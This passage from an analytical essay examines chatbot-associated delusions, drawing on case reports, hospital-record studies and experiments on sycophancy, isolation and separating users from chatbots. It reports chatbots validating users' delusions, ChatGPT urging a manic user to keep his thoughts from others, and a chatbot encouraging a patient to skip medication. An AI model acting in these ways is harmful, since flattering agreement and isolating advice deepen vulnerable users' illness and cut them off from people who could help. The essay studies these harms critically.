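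ChatGPT's replies encouraged him, connected his thoughts with world events and urged him not to share those thoughts with people who did not understand him. Both he and ChatGPT called the movement "the Herd". According to Munkholm and Østergaard, the period of intense use lasted eight weeks.

This looks like a delusion that user and chatbot built together. The chatbot based the assessment that impressed him on his own diary, so part of what felt like an outsider's insight was his own material. The diary would also help trace the delusion's origin. He wrote it before ChatGPT analysed it, so it would show whether he already had any of these ideas.

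The patient is certain that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT. Munkholm and Østergaard acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it, but still say they "fully agree" with him. A single case can't support that conclusion. First episodes of mania often come in early adulthood, sometimes in people with no family history. His uploading 200 pages and feeling deeply understood could have been ordinary curiosity or an early sign of rising mood.

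Hindsight may also have shaped the account. The patient's doctors did not recognise ChatGPT's part in his illness while he was in hospital. About six months after leaving, he read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist, and Munkholm then read the full log. Østergaard had predicted such cases in 2023. Their reading may still be right, but it would help if someone with no stake in the question also read the log.

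Munkholm and Østergaard think the woman's illness probably came from an existing vulnerability that got worse, while the man's delusions arose without one. His case is stronger evidence that a chatbot was a cause, because there was no stimulant or previous diagnosis that could also explain his delusions.

Mania complicates the question of roles. *Chatbots and delusions*, an editorial, raises the possibility that chatbots specifically affect mania as well as delusions. A manic person's grandiose beliefs can grow out of elevated mood. If hours of praise raised the man's mood, he could have become deluded without adopting any particular belief from the chatbot. The terms "primary" and "secondary" describe how a belief passes between people, so they do not fit this case well.

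### Counting cases in hospital records

Single cases can show an order of events but not how often it occurs. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, looked for cases at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Their search covered the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. They searched the notes for words related to AI and kept patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two of the researchers then read the notes and discarded chance matches, which left 73 patients:

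| What the notes describe | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use that made psychosis worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, with no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The patients' histories suggest that most of the 61% were, like the woman with the dead brother, new to psychosis but not to mental illness, so the figure is not good evidence that chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis got worse with chatbot use, 25 had taken psychiatric medication before and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. At least 14 of the 17 in a first psychotic episode must therefore have already taken psychiatric medication, and at least five must have already been in a psychiatric hospital, presumably for something other than psychosis.

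The 61% also doesn't show whether people in a first episode are more at risk, because we don't know how many such patients used chatbots without getting worse. The neutral group is a poor substitute for that number, since doctors rarely record harmless uses such as looking up a recipe. Doctors may also ask more questions about a first episode, when people are looking for an explanation.

Bergson and colleagues then sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's role, using four categories that Flathers and colleagues had proposed. They judged the chatbot to be an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, and a catalyst of illness in three previously healthy people. They placed no cases in the fourth category, coauthor, in which the chatbot develops a harmful story with the user. The remaining case fitted none of the categories.

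The zero is only weak evidence that coauthoring is rare and that users bring their delusions to chatbots that go along with them, because the researchers had doctors' notes, not chat logs. A doctor can record that ChatGPT agrees with a patient without reading the conversation, but would have to read it to see who contributed what. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that some patients tell their doctors that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it. Where doctors did read the conversations, as with the woman, the Danish man, and Shah and Morrin's patient, the chatbot had plainly helped to develop the story.

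Clinicians have different impressions of how common these cases are. The Vanderbilt team began searching after noticing more patients with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who helped devise the four categories, expected a wave of such patients that never came, according to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026). Twenty-eight cases in more than three years at a large medical centre is closer to his experience, at least for cases recorded in patients' notes.

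In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them. The largest group was 11 patients with delusions, and others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The search also found 32 patients using chatbots in ways that looked helpful, such as making sense of their symptoms.

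Østergaard, who leads the Danish group, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". Some cases must be missing, because nobody systematically asked the patients about chatbots, but the study provides no way to estimate how many. The number of such notes rose over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

### Why none of these figures is a rate of harm

The 0.07% estimate in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers users instead of patients.

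| | What it counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | 28 patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% |
| Denmark, any harm | 38 patients | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
| Denmark, delusions | 11 patients | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 0.02% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | Users active in a given week | 0.07% |

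These four figures measure different things. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, although OpenAI's is more than five times as large and has a different denominator. The Danish figure for any harm matches OpenAI's exactly, but only by coincidence, because the Danish figure includes eating disorders and self-harm.

OpenAI warns that its figure is an initial estimate and may change materially. Signs of psychosis or mania are rare, so even a small rate of false alarms matters. Suppose 300 of every million users show such signs in a given week. A system that detects 80% of them finds 240. If it also wrongly flags 460 of the remaining 999,700, it flags 700 people in all, or 0.07%, and about two-thirds of them are false alarms. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI may correct for such errors, but they show how an accurate system can still give a misleading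 total. OpenAI's system will also miss deluded users who never mention the delusion to ChatGPT.

Better detection would still not produce a rate of delusions caused by chatbots, because that rate is a difference:

rate caused = rate of new delusions among users − rate the same users would have had without chatbots

Hospital records don't supply the first term, because they count patients, many of whom may never have used a chatbot, and miss the many deluded users who never see a psychiatrist. OpenAI counts users but doesn't separate new delusions from old ones. Nobody has measured the second term, which would require comparing users with similar people who don't use chatbots or who use a less agreeable one.

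The true rate could be higher or lower than any of the shares in the table. Doctors who don't ask about chatbots will miss cases, and doctors who have read about "AI psychosis" may blame a chatbot for an illness that had already begun.

### A cause, or a head start

Many human secondaries had a comorbidity. The Vanderbilt patients look at least as vulnerable, since 25 of 28 had taken psychiatric medication before. But the two groups came to doctors' attention in different ways. A human secondary is often found because the primary is ill enough to need help, and might never have seen a psychiatrist otherwise. A chatbot user has no human primary, so he usually reaches hospital only if he is seriously ill himself. Recorded chatbot users should therefore resemble primaries more than secondaries, regardless of what the chatbot did.

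As with human secondaries, it is hard to tell whether contact caused the illness or only brought it forward. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported the woman's case, tells López González that there are three possibilities. Heavy chatbot use may be a symptom of psychosis, as frequent showers are a sign of mania in one of his patients. It may trigger psychosis in someone who would never otherwise have had it. Or it may make an illness that was coming anyway start sooner or get worse.

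The many first episodes at Vanderbilt fit all three. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. If so, they are more exposed to a chatbot's explanations, as she argues, but they would also turn to a chatbot because they were becoming ill. The median age of the 28 was 27.5, which doesn't settle the matter either, because psychosis often begins in early adulthood with or without a chatbot.

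Following people for long enough could show whether chatbots cause additional cases of psychosis or only bring forward cases that would have occurred anyway. Imagine 1,000 people who would all have become psychotic during the next ten years without chatbots, 100 in each year. If chatbots bring every illness forward by up to a year, 200 people fall ill in the first year, 100 in each of the next eight, and nobody in the tenth, so the total is still 1,000. If chatbots cause additional illness, the ten-year total rises, though the first-year figures could be the same in both cases.

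Becoming ill earlier is still a serious harm, because an extra year of health may be enough to finish a degree or settle into a job. But it is different from psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, and the two harms need separate estimates.

The follow-up so far is much too short. The Danish man was well and working full-time seven months after leaving hospital, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed. His recovery fits an illness that depended on ChatGPT, but it also fits bipolar disorder, in which years can pass between episodes. The woman's second episode after three months points more towards a lasting vulnerability, although she was also taking the stimulant again and sleeping too little.

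Sarma thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he told UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that nobody knows for sure. He is probably right about most patients, but the claim is hard to disprove. Pierre and colleagues' list of possible hidden risks includes caffeine, recent stress, belief in the paranormal and a willingness to suspend disbelief, and almost everyone has at least one of these. If doctors decide after someone becomes ill that the person must have been vulnerable, no case could count against the claim. To test the claim, researchers would have to record the risk factors first and then see who becomes ill.

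A planned study by the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford should help establish the order of events. It will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric and treatment records, so researchers can see whether changes in the conversations came before or after changes in the patient.

### Dominance without a dominant partner

In the 1877 account of folie à deux, the primary is the dominant partner, who imposes a delusion on a weaker one. A chatbot can sound dominant because it answers immediately and fluently on any subject, but in other ways it fits the role poorly.

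The chatbot gives way when challenged, which is unlike a dominant partner. The woman's remark that GPT-5 was "much harder to manipulate" suggests that she had found GPT-4o easy to steer. Her first chatbot warned her that her request was impossible, but she persisted until its answers came closer to what she wanted. Shah and Morrin's patient, whose illness followed heavy drug use, asked whether he had created a parallel universe. ChatGPT agreed only in the sense that his perception had shifted, which softened the idea without opposing it.

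A chatbot also doesn't need the user. According to Deutsch, a human primary gains a companion in the delusion and so has a reason to press for agreement. A company may want its users to keep talking, but its chatbot loses nothing when one leaves.

The user's need can still be intense. The 19-year-old called Noah "the only person that understands me". But he could contradict Noah all night without driving it away. Fear of losing the partner may keep a user in the conversation, but it can't easily make them hold a particular belief.

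Finally, a chatbot may hold no lasting belief. If the chatbot has no stored memory, only the user can bring the delusion back the next day. If anything, the user has the active role that Lasègue and Falret gave to the primary, and the chatbot fills the role of the docile partner in constant contact.

A defender of the comparison could reply that dominance matters only because it gets a belief accepted. If fluent agreement has the same effect, it doesn't matter that the chatbot defers to the user.

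Some evidence supports this. Shah and Morrin's patient had used AI at home and at work for several years and had come to trust it because it answered ordinary questions correctly. The patient still trusted it when the subject changed to enlightenment. Shah and Morrin also cite evidence that chatbots can be as persuasive as people, and Pierre and colleagues cite experiments in which users overestimated the accuracy of chatbots' answers. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire that asks patients how often they believe AI over a human expert.

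Chatbots have also affected what patients do. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas say Noah's encouragement to skip doses probably contributed to the failure of the 19-year-old's treatment, though he may have had other reasons to stop taking his medication. A chatbot advised the young man in Denmark to keep his thoughts secret. Both kinds of influence fit the old picture of a dominant primary better than flattery does.

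This can happen even when users do not regard the chatbot as superhuman. Pierre and colleagues suggest that "deification", treating a chatbot as a godlike intelligence, may be a risk factor, but their patient is a poor example of this. She had worked with language models, understood how they worked and spoke of manipulating one.

The difficulty with the argument is that people who accept an authority should believe it even when it contradicts them, as a patient who trusts her doctor tends to believe bad news as well as good. ChatGPT clearly warned the woman that her brother's mind could not be downloaded, but the warning did not stop her, and she believed ChatGPT's encouragement. The 19-year-old accepted Noah's view of his medication, but he already held that view. These users seem to have treated the chatbot as an authority mainly when it agreed with them.

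Fluent agreement can therefore have some of the same effects as authority, making a person more certain of a belief and more willing to act on it. There is much less evidence that it can make someone accept an unwelcome idea, as a domineering parent might.

Lasègue and Falret remarked that people give in to a delusion when it promises something they have long dreamed of. This remark fits these patients better than the two men's first condition, dominance. The woman wanted her brother back, the girl wanted her feelings returned, and the man in Denmark said the replies made him feel "very special".

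If agreement works mainly through such wishes, chatbot-associated delusions should more often be grandiose, romantic or spiritual than the delusions human pairs share, which are mostly persecutory. The press cases that Morrin and colleagues collected tend to fit this pattern, but Soelberg's belief that his mother was poisoning him was persecutory, and journalists may prefer stories about awakenings and love affairs. Researchers could test this better with hospital records, by comparing the themes of chatbot-associated delusions with those of delusions in other patients of the same age and diagnosis.

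## Isolation with a chatbot, and what separation from it can achieve

Isolation is better documented than dominance in human pairs, and several patients with chatbot-associated delusions had also drifted away from other people. Someone who links chatbots to isolation may be making any of three claims:

- Isolated people use chatbots more.
- Heavy use isolates people further.
- Chatbots discourage users from seeking advice elsewhere.

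Each claim calls for a different response. If people who are already isolated use chatbots more, taking the chatbot away leaves them isolated and without a companion. If heavy use isolates people, cutting down should help. If chatbots' replies discourage users from consulting others, developers need to change those replies.

### Loneliness and heavy use

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as pet names or reliance on the chatbot for support. They compared "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day, with a random sample of voice mode users. Power users showed every sign more often, but most of the emotional use came from a few of them. A typical power user showed a given sign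 in under 1% of conversations, but a few showed it in more than half.

Among power users with at least 14 days of activity, most signs of emotional use held steady or declined over time, and only a small group showed a rise. Some decline was likely anyway, because people qualified as power users on a day of unusually heavy use.

These records can't show whether loneliness or heavy use came first, so the same team ran a trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

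On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes. People who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's earlier score on the same measure. If the published coefficients are per minute, as the paper's graphs suggest, ten extra minutes a day was associated with about 0.3 points more loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4.

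Participants chose how long to chat, so this finding doesn't establish that heavy use isolates people. Adjusting for loneliness at the start accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for a man whose girlfriend leaves him in the second week and who then chats more because he is lonelier. Phang and colleagues also report that participants' emotional state at the start could strongly influence how much they used ChatGPT, which supports the claim that loneliness leads to use, though heavy use could also isolate people.

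The trial also provides little evidence about extreme use. Its heaviest user averaged just under 28 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the month, while the 47-year-old man whose case the newspapers reported had spent more than 300 hours talking to his chatbot.

### Agreement and other people's company

Researchers can more easily randomise how agreeable a chatbot is than how long people use it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomised how agreeable GPT-4o was. They instructed one version to affirm the user's views. For a neutral version, they had the model write an ordinary reply, then removed any validating language in a second pass.

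In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with one of the two versions and then predicted how a talk about it with a friend, relative or partner would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to be understood (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26). Both differences are small. A random person from the sycophantic group would expect to need more effort than a random person from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

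A longer experiment followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, but they spent no less time with other people.

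This is the best evidence for the second claim, but it supports only a mild form of that claim. Within three weeks, sycophancy made other people's company a little less satisfying but didn't make users withdraw from it. The effects were no stronger in people with weaker social networks. This fits poorly with the account of Dohnány and colleagues, who attribute the bad outcomes in the two 2025 studies to a subset of the most isolated participants.

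Sycophancy may also make it harder to repair a relationship after a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, those with a sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced that they had been right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

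The word "dependence" in the title is too strong for this evidence, which shows that people wanted to use the chatbot again after one conversation, not that they were unable to stop. In the two experiments that used written scenarios, the comparison reply agreed with people who thought the user was in the wrong, so the difference could come partly from criticism making people doubt themselves, and not only from flattery making them surer. In a separate experiment on conflicts, Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery did not make people blame the other person more than neutral replies did.

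### Advice to keep away from others

The evidence that chatbots tell users to avoid other people comes mainly from individual cases. ChatGPT urged the young man in Denmark not to share his thoughts with people who would not understand them. Such advice is especially harmful during a delusion because it cuts the user off from the people most likely to notice that something is wrong.

In ordinary conversations, by contrast, ChatGPT sometimes encourages contact with other people. In the text version of Fang and colleagues' trial, an average of 23% of its messages reminded the user of the value of human connection, and about 15% suggested a social activity. The researchers assigned personal topics to many participants, so everyday rates may be lower. Still, the figures indicate that ChatGPT did not routinely try to isolate its users.

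A chatbot can also reduce the outside advice a user gets without arguing against it. People who feel they have talked about a problem enough may not raise it with a friend. In an earlier version of their paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the sycophantic chatbot's replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view. A user could therefore miss the other side of the story even if every reply recommended talking to a friend.

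### Isolated in a full house

A human pair can be cut off together, like the mother and daughter in Geneva who saw hardly anyone for ten years, but a chatbot user can be isolated even in a busy household. The 13-year-old girl lived with her parents, who knew nothing about the thousands of messages she exchanged, and Soelberg lived with his mother. A doctor who recorded only whether patients lived alone would not have counted the girl or Soelberg as isolated.

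For a chatbot user, it is more useful to ask who else has heard the belief and been free to doubt it. Someone may eat with his family every evening but discuss his discovery only with ChatGPT. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their participants became less satisfied with other people's company but spent no less time in it.

A chatbot can also supply more outside information than an isolated human partner can. A daughter shut in with her deluded mother has few other sources of information. A chatbot user can ask about the symptoms of mania and may get an accurate answer. ChatGPT told Shah and Morrin's patient to get enough sleep, which was good advice. But the user chooses the questions, and the replies may include only the facts that suit him. Access to outside facts therefore gives less protection than contact with someone who brings up unwelcome subjects without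 being asked.

### What separation could mean

Separating a human pair means putting the two people in different places, but separating a user from a chatbot could mean at least five things, which remove different parts of the exchange.

| Form of separation | What it removes | What remains | Nearest counterpart in a human pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping use | All new replies | The user's belief and any saved chats | Parting the pair |
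| Deleting stored memory | Ideas carried over from earlier chats | The model's sycophancy | None, since a partner can't forget on request |
| Starting a new conversation | The long exchange the model was continuing | Stored memory, unless the user turns it off | A brief parting |
| Changing model | One model's habits | Whatever the user tells the new one | Moving in with someone else |
| Changing the model for everyone | The same habits, for all users | Each user's belief | Treating the partner |

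Whether retraining the chatbot counts as treating the primary depends on where the delusion began. It does if the chatbot introduced the delusion. If the user brought it, he is the primary and needs treatment himself, and retraining only makes the chatbot less likely to agree with him.

Starting a new conversation should help somewhat, because it removes the chat history. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues replayed real chat logs to different models and found that each extra 100 messages of history raised the rate of relationship-building behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest, by about six percentage points. However, the user can restore much of that history by pasting in a summary.

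Deleting a chatbot's memory of past conversations may do little to weaken a user's attachment to it. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, users of the sycophantic version felt better understood as the weeks went by, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

Deleting past conversations can even hide a problem, because software with access to only one conversation at a time can't detect a pattern across several. Karthik Sarma, the San Francisco psychiatrist, told UCSF Magazine about a colleague's patient who worries about her health and gives ChatGPT the same prompt 20 times a day. Each reply is suitably reassuring, but the repetition could make her anxiety worse.

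Changing the model alters the replies more reliably. In the same replayed logs, GPT-4o showed relationship-building behaviour in 36.0% of its replies and GPT-5.4 in 11.1%. The woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother relapsed despite a similar change.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI separated a very large number of users from GPT-4o by making GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. Many objected under the hashtag #keep4o. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), they described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and its successors as "cold" and "soulless". OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced it would retire the model in February 2026. Some access continued, since Ibrahim and colleagues were still running experiments on a version of GPT-4o that spring.

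*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes comments from the days after the change. A Japanese user who had thought of the model as a friend wrote, "I cried all morning." Others complained about more practical problems, such as weaker reasoning. The researchers selected these comments for clarity, so the sample can't show how many users were grieving and how many just wanted a better tool.

Similar reactions had followed changes to apps sold as companions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) cites reports that many users of one such app, Replika, were distraught when the company scaled back its romantic features. The paper notes that researchers have studied such losses very little, and mostly with dedicated companion products. GPT-4o's users had instead become attached to a general assistant, which many people use for everyday tasks such as email.

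Distress at losing a chatbot is not a sign of delusion. A lonely person can miss a comforting routine while knowing what the software is. The distress does suggest that separation hurts users, as it does human pairs, and it may also explain why some users go back. Brosnahan and Lipińska argue that leaving a chatbot can feel like breaking off a relationship. The comments fit that description but don't prove it, since people also complain bitterly when a favourite café closes.

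The withdrawal of GPT-4o could have been a useful test of whether the model kept delusions going. OpenAI could compare how often the same users expressed delusional ideas before and after the withdrawal, and check whether those who paid to return got worse again. Public complaints can't answer this, because they record how people felt about the model and not whether their beliefs changed.

Hospital records offer only a hint of a fault specific to GPT-4o. Psychiatric News reports that of the 28 Vanderbilt patients whose psychosis the researchers linked to chatbot use, 24 came to the hospital's attention after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. The search covered about 40 months, 23 of them after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 patients in the later period. But chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it both grew over those years, which could explain the difference.

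### Stopping, medication and sleep

Evidence that people recover when they stop using a chatbot has the same weakness as evidence on separating human pairs, because several things change at once. Shah and Morrin's patient and the 13-year-old girl both lost access to their chatbots, but both also had hospital treatment.

The young man in Denmark recovered without an antipsychotic, so his recovery is the hardest to attribute to medication. But the admission also changed his surroundings, and some acute episodes clear up within weeks, so we can't conclude from his case that ending the intense chatbot use caused the recovery.

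The relapse of the woman whose brother had died is also hard to interpret, because her medication and sleep had changed as well as her chatbot use.

Sleep is especially hard to separate from chatbot use. A person who is becoming manic sleeps less and has more hours to chat, and chatting late at night can keep a person awake. A ban on night-time use might achieve most of the benefit of stopping the chatbot if stopping helps mainly by restoring sleep, but the time of day shouldn't matter if it helps by ending the chatbot's agreement with the user's delusions.

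Chat logs could help here because they are usually timestamped. A doctor can see when the patient was awake and compare those hours with the dates of medication changes. Lost sleep becomes a more likely cause if the delusional messages increased only after several short nights, while the conversation becomes a more likely cause if they increased when the patient was still sleeping normally.

A randomised trial would separate the effects better. All patients could receive the usual treatment, including medication and help with sleep, and a random half could also stop using chatbots. If 60% would recover within a month on the usual treatment alone and 75% if they also stopped, researchers would need about 150 patients in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Vanderbilt found 28 suitable patients in 40 months. At that rate one medical centre would need about 36 years, so many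 hospitals would have to take part.

### What doctors can ask

Doctors can find out about chatbot use now, without waiting for trials. Dohnány and colleagues propose seven areas to cover in an assessment:

1. *Usage.* How often does the patient use chatbots?
2. *Personalisation.* Has the patient given the chatbot instructions on how to behave, or personal information that it stores?
3. *Relationship.* Is it a tool, a companion or something else? Does it seem to understand the patient in ways that others don't, and does the patient now talk less to friends and family?
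4. *Symptoms.* Does the patient discuss symptoms or unusual experiences with it, and how does it usually respond?
5. *Beliefs.* Has it confirmed experiences or beliefs that other people have questioned, and did that make the patient more confident?
6. *Decisions.* Has the patient made important decisions on its advice, and has it ever told the patient to do anything?
7. *Dependence.* Could the patient live without it, and has being unable to use it caused distress?

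The questions on symptoms, beliefs and decisions seem the most useful, because the answers can change what a doctor does that day. For example, if a chatbot advises a patient against medication, the doctor needs to discuss this with the patient. The question about frequency is less informative by itself, since a programmer may use a chatbot all day without harm.

Dohnány and colleagues offer these questions as a guide for conversation, without scores or cut-offs. The list omits sleep and the date the belief began, which a doctor needs to judge what the chatbot contributed. It also relies on the patient's account. A patient who regards the chatbot as a sacred secret may answer no to every question, so the doctor has reason to ask to see the log and to ask the family as well.

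Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire that includes warning signs from gambling and gaming disorders, such as hiding the habit or trying to stop and failing. It also covers functional dependence (being unable to complete tasks without a chatbot) and relational dependence (preferring its company to that of family or friends). The questionnaire is meant to detect problematic use in general, so someone could show several of these signs without having a delusion, or have a delusion after two weeks of use without ever having tried to stop.

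Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, advises psychiatrists to ask patients regularly about their relationship with AI, because using it may be leading them to talk less to other people. She also suggests validating patients' experiences so that they begin to turn to clinicians and family to make sense of them. This is sensible if the patient went to the chatbot because nobody else would listen. A clinician can validate a patient's fear that the neighbours are poisoning the well without agreeing that they are, whereas a sycophantic chatbot is likely to endorse the belief along with the fear.

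Dohnány and colleagues also want clinicians to teach patients that a chatbot plays a role and is not a person. That may help patients who believe the chatbot is conscious, but it is unlikely to be enough for the rest. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattering replies had about the same effect whether participants thought they came from a person or an AI. The woman who tried to reach her brother already understood how language models worked.

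### Safeguards in the product

Developers can change what a chatbot writes, how it sounds, or what choices it gives users. The evidence favours changing what it writes.

A cooler tone has not clearly helped. Cheng and colleagues found that a machine-like style did not weaken the effect of flattery on people's judgements. Fang and colleagues tested a deliberately professional voice. Among people who used the chatbot for longer each day, this voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. Participants chose how long to talk, so the voice may not have caused this, but the result gives no reason to expect that a colder manner protects users.

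Letting users choose their chatbot is also a weak safeguard. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to continue with. Those people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. A setting that lets users turn off flattery will mostly protect people who already dislike it.

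Removing validation from a chatbot's replies has a small measured effect on people. The 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction comes from comparing a chatbot told to flatter with one whose validating language was removed in a second pass. An ordinary chatbot probably falls somewhere between the two, so adding such a filter to a real product could have an even smaller benefit. The experiment didn't test whether the filter would make anyone less deluded.

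The measured improvements are in chatbots' replies, not in patients' delusions. GPT-5.4's lower scores in the replayed logs are encouraging, but replaying logs doesn't test how a patient would respond. A safeguard could improve every reply and still leave a patient convinced of his delusion, or lead him to switch to a more agreeable chatbot.

Dohnány and colleagues point out that content filters catch openly dangerous text, such as a statement about suicide, but tend to miss a belief that grows a little with each exchange. They suggest tests with longer conversations, protections that tighten when software detects signs of vulnerability, and a central system for reporting harm, modelled on the British "yellow card" scheme for the side effects of medicines. Such reports would reveal new problems faster than case studies do, but they could not show how common a problem is, because nobody would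 know how many cases went unreported.

### Stopping altogether or limiting use

Complete abstinence is the simplest rule to explain and to check. It makes most sense when the delusion is about the chatbot itself. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is a trapped consciousness can take every friendly reply as more evidence, even one that denies it. Abstinence is also a reasonable precaution for someone who is acutely ill and sleeping badly, because the replies could do damage and a few weeks without a chatbot rarely does much.

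The drawbacks of separation grow as the weeks go on. Some people need a chatbot for work or study, and a patient who finds the rule impossible may hide his use, leaving the doctor without the log. Others would lose a support they value. Dohnány and colleagues cite studies in which some users reported feeling happier, or having fewer suicidal thoughts, after talking to chatbots. Taking that support away from an isolated person without replacing it could do harm, much as separating a pair can leave one of them without a carer.

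Limited use keeps some of these benefits but is harder to supervise. A doctor and patient might agree on no chatbot use at night, no stored memory, a model that scores well on tests with delusional conversations, and a log that both can read. They might also agree that the patient won't discuss the delusion with the chatbot. That last rule is the weakest because the patient has to recognise when a question relates to the delusion. The man with the stock-market theory, for example, would have seen a question about tariffs as ordinary research.

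None of the studies of loneliness, dependence or sycophancy compared abstinence with limited use in patients, so the choice is a matter of judgement. For most people whose delusions grew during conversations with a chatbot, a fair compromise seems to be a short period without chatbots while they are acutely ill, then a gradual return for practical tasks. Someone who has relapsed after returning has more reason to stay away. The Vanderbilt patients whose notes mention using chatbots only for recipes have no obvious reason to stop.

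Whichever they choose, the patient and doctor should name someone who will notice if things go wrong. A person whose mood is rising may feel that he has never been better and that the agreement no longer applies to him. If his sister knows that he has started writing to ChatGPT at four in the morning, she can call the clinic before he abandons the agreement.
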